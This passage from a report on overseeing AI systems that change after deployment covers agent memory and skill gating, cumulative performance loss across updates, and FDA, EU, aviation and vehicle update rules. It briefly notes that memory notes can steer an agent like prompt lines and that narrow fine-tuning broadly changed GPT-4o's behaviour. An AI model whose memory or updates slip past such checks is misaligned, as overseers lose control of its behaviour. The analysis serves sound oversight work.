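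One solution is to treat ordinary facts in memory as input, like the contents of an email. The operator then freezes the weights, the standing instructions, the tools, the permissions, and the procedure for writing and retrieving notes. Each test task comes with a sample of memory. Some samples should be as large and cluttered as the agent's memory will be after a year, since an agent that finds the right note among 20 may pick the wrong one among 20,000.

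This does not work for notes that tell the agent how to act. A note such as "Pay this supplier's invoices without asking" has the same effect as a line in the prompt, so it should go through the gate, as should a new skill. The operator can also set limits that no note can change, such as a fixed list of permitted tools or a spending limit that ordinary software enforces. Lonkar advises against relying only on a learned classifier for any rule that must not be broken.

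Skills that pass one at a time can still lead to bio-creep, the gradual build-up of small losses that each test tolerates. Lonkar therefore tests protected abilities against a fixed reference version instead of the latest one. Eventually the reference becomes outdated, and the operator has to compare its replacement with it directly. The losses these comparisons tolerate also add up. If every comparison allows a two-point loss, then after three replacements the reference could be six points below the first, and a candidate that passes could be eight points below.

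Old material can also become wrong when the rules change. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (Salas, 2026) studied this with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a language model to a task. One adapter was trained on examples that followed an old policy, and another on updated examples that contradicted the old ones in 32 cases. When the test prompts did not mention the policy, the two adapters gave identical plans on all 80 test inputs, so a release test with those inputs could not have detected the difference between them. This single case does not show how often this happens.

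Salas recommends checking the training examples themselves against the current policy. A record of what each example depends on can limit rechecking to the examples a policy change affects, which seems efficient, but the record may have gaps that nothing in it would reveal. In a synthetic study of six policy changes, complete records identified all 40 examples that had become invalid. With one important link missing for each change, they identified only 34. A separate check of every remaining example caught the other six.

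The same reasoning applies to an agent's notes. If a company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, a search for notes linked to the old policy will miss a summary that someone copied without its source, so the agent would have to recheck every note. A program can do this quickly if each refund rule is stored as a number in a database. If the notes are free text, another language model will probably have to judge them, and the operator needs to know how often that model misses an outdated note.

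## How regulators treat systems that change after approval

In some industries, an outside authority must approve the first version of a system before it goes into service. The law then determines which later versions the manufacturer can release without further approval. These rules vary considerably between industries.

| Product | Changes that may go live without fresh outside approval | Changes that need it |
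|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the US | Minor changes, and significant ones that follow a plan the FDA has authorised | Other significant changes |
| High-risk AI systems in the EU, from December 2027 | Changes that affect neither compliance nor purpose, and changes planned in the original assessment | Other changes, if an outside body took part in the original assessment |
| General-purpose AI models in the EU | All | None |
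| Aircraft | Minor design changes | Major design changes |
| Road vehicles under UN Regulation 156 | Updates that don't affect an approved function | Updates that do |

### Plans for medical devices in the United States

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer generally has to apply again to make a significant change, so one that retrains its model every month could have to submit 12 applications a year.

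In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and the FDA's August 2025 edition of the same guidance keeps them:

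- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also gives the expected frequency of updates and whether all devices will get the same version. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with criteria for passing that it sets in advance. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites.
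- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

The changes must stay within the device's intended use. A plan might cover retraining on more data, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving performance for a patient group that previously had too little data.

The manufacturer keeps the test results it would otherwise send to the FDA. The agency doesn't review each new version before release, and if the manufacturer later applies for something else, the agency doesn't intend to review the earlier planned changes again. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seek to seize it or get an injunction. The August edition of the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk,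 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

### The FDA's example of a patient monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The retrained version's sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, has to stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points.

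The manufacturer collects data and retrains the model as the protocol requires. In the test, false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer then updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the new version without a new application.

In a second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must submit a new application to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions.

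The margin is measured from the original device, not the latest version, which protects against bio-creep. Every update has to show a sensitivity above 87%. But if the tenth update raises sensitivity to 96%, the eleventh could lower it to 89% and still pass. Feng and colleagues found the same weakness when they simulated a policy that tests only against the first version. A manufacturer can avoid it by also testing each candidate against the version in service.

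US law applies a similar safeguard when a new device is compared with an existing one. Many makers bring a device to market by showing that it is equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has been updated under a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed. The maker can use an updated version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

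The FDA's other examples show how narrow the permission is.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients instead of doctors |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, if the manufacturer tests it against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
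| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |

### Automatic updates and failed tests

The FDA will consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, including continuous learning. It regards these devices as more complex, suggests that manufacturers limit what an automatic update may change, and recommends discussing the plan with the agency first. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is not general permission for a device to learn by itself or for its maker to replace the model at will. A device that adjusts one threshold within a tested range would meet these conditions much more easily than one that continually retrains all its weights.

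The protocol should also say what happens when a candidate fails its test. According to *Small Change*, a law firm's analysis (Baumhardt, 2025), the manufacturer has to promise to record any "unresolvable failure" and not to release the change. It may test again if it can resolve the failure or finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

Repeating a test is sensible when, for example, somebody loaded the wrong images. But each repeat gives a bad candidate another chance to pass by luck, so a careful plan would limit the number of repeats and require fresh data for each.

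### How manufacturers have used the plans

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. This is partly because the FDA didn't publish its final guidance until December 2024. Dabek and colleagues suspect that there are also barriers nobody has identified yet.

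Each plan was also checked for four items: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. All four were reported for 72% of the plans. For the others, a hospital might have trouble finding out what the manufacturer is allowed to change.

One example of an update under a plan is Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 when this information is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

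| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan allowed a loss of 10 points on either measure, so version 2 passed easily. The gain in sensitivity amounts to three more patients, which could be due to chance. The margin is also generous, because a loss of 10 points from a sensitivity of 41% would mean missing about a quarter of the cases that version 1 finds.

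Results from the same 300 patients had supported the authorisation of version 1. None of these patients were in the training data, and testing both versions on the same patients reduces chance variation. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer, consider this far more efficient than a new clinical study for each update, but acknowledge that it isn't a new independent validation. The test will also become less informative if the company keeps using these patients to guide later versions.

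### Substantial modification in the European Union

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include many AI-enabled medical devices and systems for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. Before the provider (the company that markets the system) can sell it, the system needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. For many medical devices, an outside organisation called a notified body takes part. For hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself, so even a completely new version needs no outside approval.

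Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) explicitly exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will remain compliant as it changes.

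Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act does not specify how detailed this description has to be. "Retraining on new data to maintain accuracy" would cover almost anything, whereas a margin like the patient monitor's would rule out many versions. Until there are standards, Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it changes the clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. Under this cautious reading, an unplanned improvement would also need a new assessment.

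Khan and Saeed apply their reading to a medical triage system built on another company's general-purpose model. The supplier retrains the model, and the system starts to rank patients differently even though the hospital has changed nothing. They would require a new assessment and a return to the last validated version in the meantime. Returning to that version is possible only if the supplier still offers the old model, so the buyer's contract should commit the supplier to keeping it available.

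Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, the sepsis model's warnings change the patient records it later learns from. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible, and take measures against any that remain. The article sets no numerical limit, and it isn't clear whether the duty also covers a fixed model that engineers retrain every few months on data from the field.

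None of these duties is in force for high-risk systems yet. According to Khan and Saeed's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Khan and Saeed add that the European Commission may now limit some of the requirements for such products where existing product law protects people equally well.

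Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives a provider a reason to keep an old version in service even when a better one is ready.

### Updates to general-purpose models

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, don't require outside approval at any stage. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For the most capable models, a company that signs the code's safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable.

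The company must update the report when it has reason to believe this justification no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. The AI Office can investigate and demand corrections, but the company doesn't have to wait for its permission.

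The company therefore has to recognise which updates matter. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have subtle effects, so under a rule like this it might well have decided that no new assessment was needed.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Computing power is easy to measure, but it's a poor guide to how much an update changes a model's behaviour. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour across many subjects by training it on 6,000 examples, which took a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to reach that threshold.

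### Aircraft

The AI Act leaves aircraft and road vehicles largely to their own laws. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes between learned AI, which stays fixed in service, and learning AI, which continues to change. A manufacturer can retrain a learned system on the ground and assess the new version before it flies. A learning system would need continuing assurance in operation. The roadmap favours introducing AI gradually, starting with low-risk uses. It doesn't set approval rules, so manufacturers still have to agree with the FAA on how to show that a particular system is safe.

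The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also limits its guidance to models that are frozen at approval. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, but not systems that learn in operation. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

The FAA and EASA would both treat a retrained model as a change to the aircraft's design. The agency itself has to approve major changes. Minor changes are those with no appreciable effect on characteristics such as reliability. A design organisation with the right EASA approval can clear these, and in the US, manufacturers can clear them using a method the FAA has accepted. Aviation therefore comes closest to a strict hold-and-verify policy, which is reasonable for an industry whose acceptable failure rates are far too low to demonstrate by trial in service.

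### Road vehicles

UN Regulation 156, which the EU, Japan, the UK and others apply, lets car manufacturers send out many software updates without seeking approval for each one. An authority first audits the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer then has to determine and record whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval, such as braking or steering. If it doesn't, as with an update to the music player, the manufacturer can send it out immediately. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to contact the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one.

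An identification number links each approved function to its software, so an inspector can check which version a car is running. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the car must restore the previous version or go into a safe state. This protects drivers from a faulty installation, but not from new software that installs correctly and drives worse.

The US does not apply the regulation. Car makers there certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the federal government can order a recall afterwards. Waymo can therefore use its own criteria to decide whether a software release is ready.

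### What a plan agreed in advance verifies

A regulator that approves a plan has examined a procedure and a range of changes, but none of the future models. This gives much weaker assurance than the spam-filter tests described earlier, where testing the two ends of the threshold range covered every setting between them. The patient monitor's plan covers "retraining with more data", which could produce a huge number of different models, and whether each one is acceptable depends on the test it gets later.

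The risk of accepting a bad model adds up over a long series of updates, so the regulator should ask how many bad models the update procedure will accept over its lifetime. The FDA can estimate this number before it authorises a plan, because it asks for the expected frequency of updates.

Supporters of these plans mainly emphasise speed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without them, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that would help patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that under the older rules an improvement could take years to reach clinics. Such a delay might leave clinics with worse predictions. At the Perth children's hospital, bed forecasts were clearly worse with yearly retraining than with monthly retraining.

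Perhaps a better argument is that the manufacturer has to commit to its criteria before it sees any results. OpenAI could overrule its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update, but a device maker whose candidate misses a criterion in its plan can't simply decide that it is good enough.

BioWorld's *AdvaMed AI policy document criticizes FDA's AI PCCP guidance* reports that AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, calls the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for them. The plans also pose a practical problem for manufacturers because they cover only changes that somebody foresaw. The repair for an unexpected fault may therefore have to go through a slower review, even though it could be the most urgent change.

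The main weakness for patients is that nobody outside the company has to review the test results before a new version goes into use. The FDA can inspect the records later, but by then the version may have been in use for months. Regulators could reduce this risk at little cost by requiring manufacturers to publish the test results for every update, or by running the tests themselves on data the manufacturer has never seen. The criteria can also go out of date. A margin that was safe for patients in 2025 may be too wide if hospitals start to use the device on sicker people.

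These plans suit devices with a narrow purpose, because a few measures cover most of what can go wrong. For a patient monitor, those measures include sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. A plan for a general-purpose chatbot would have to list the behaviours that an update might damage, and the experiments with insecure code suggest that any such list would miss some.
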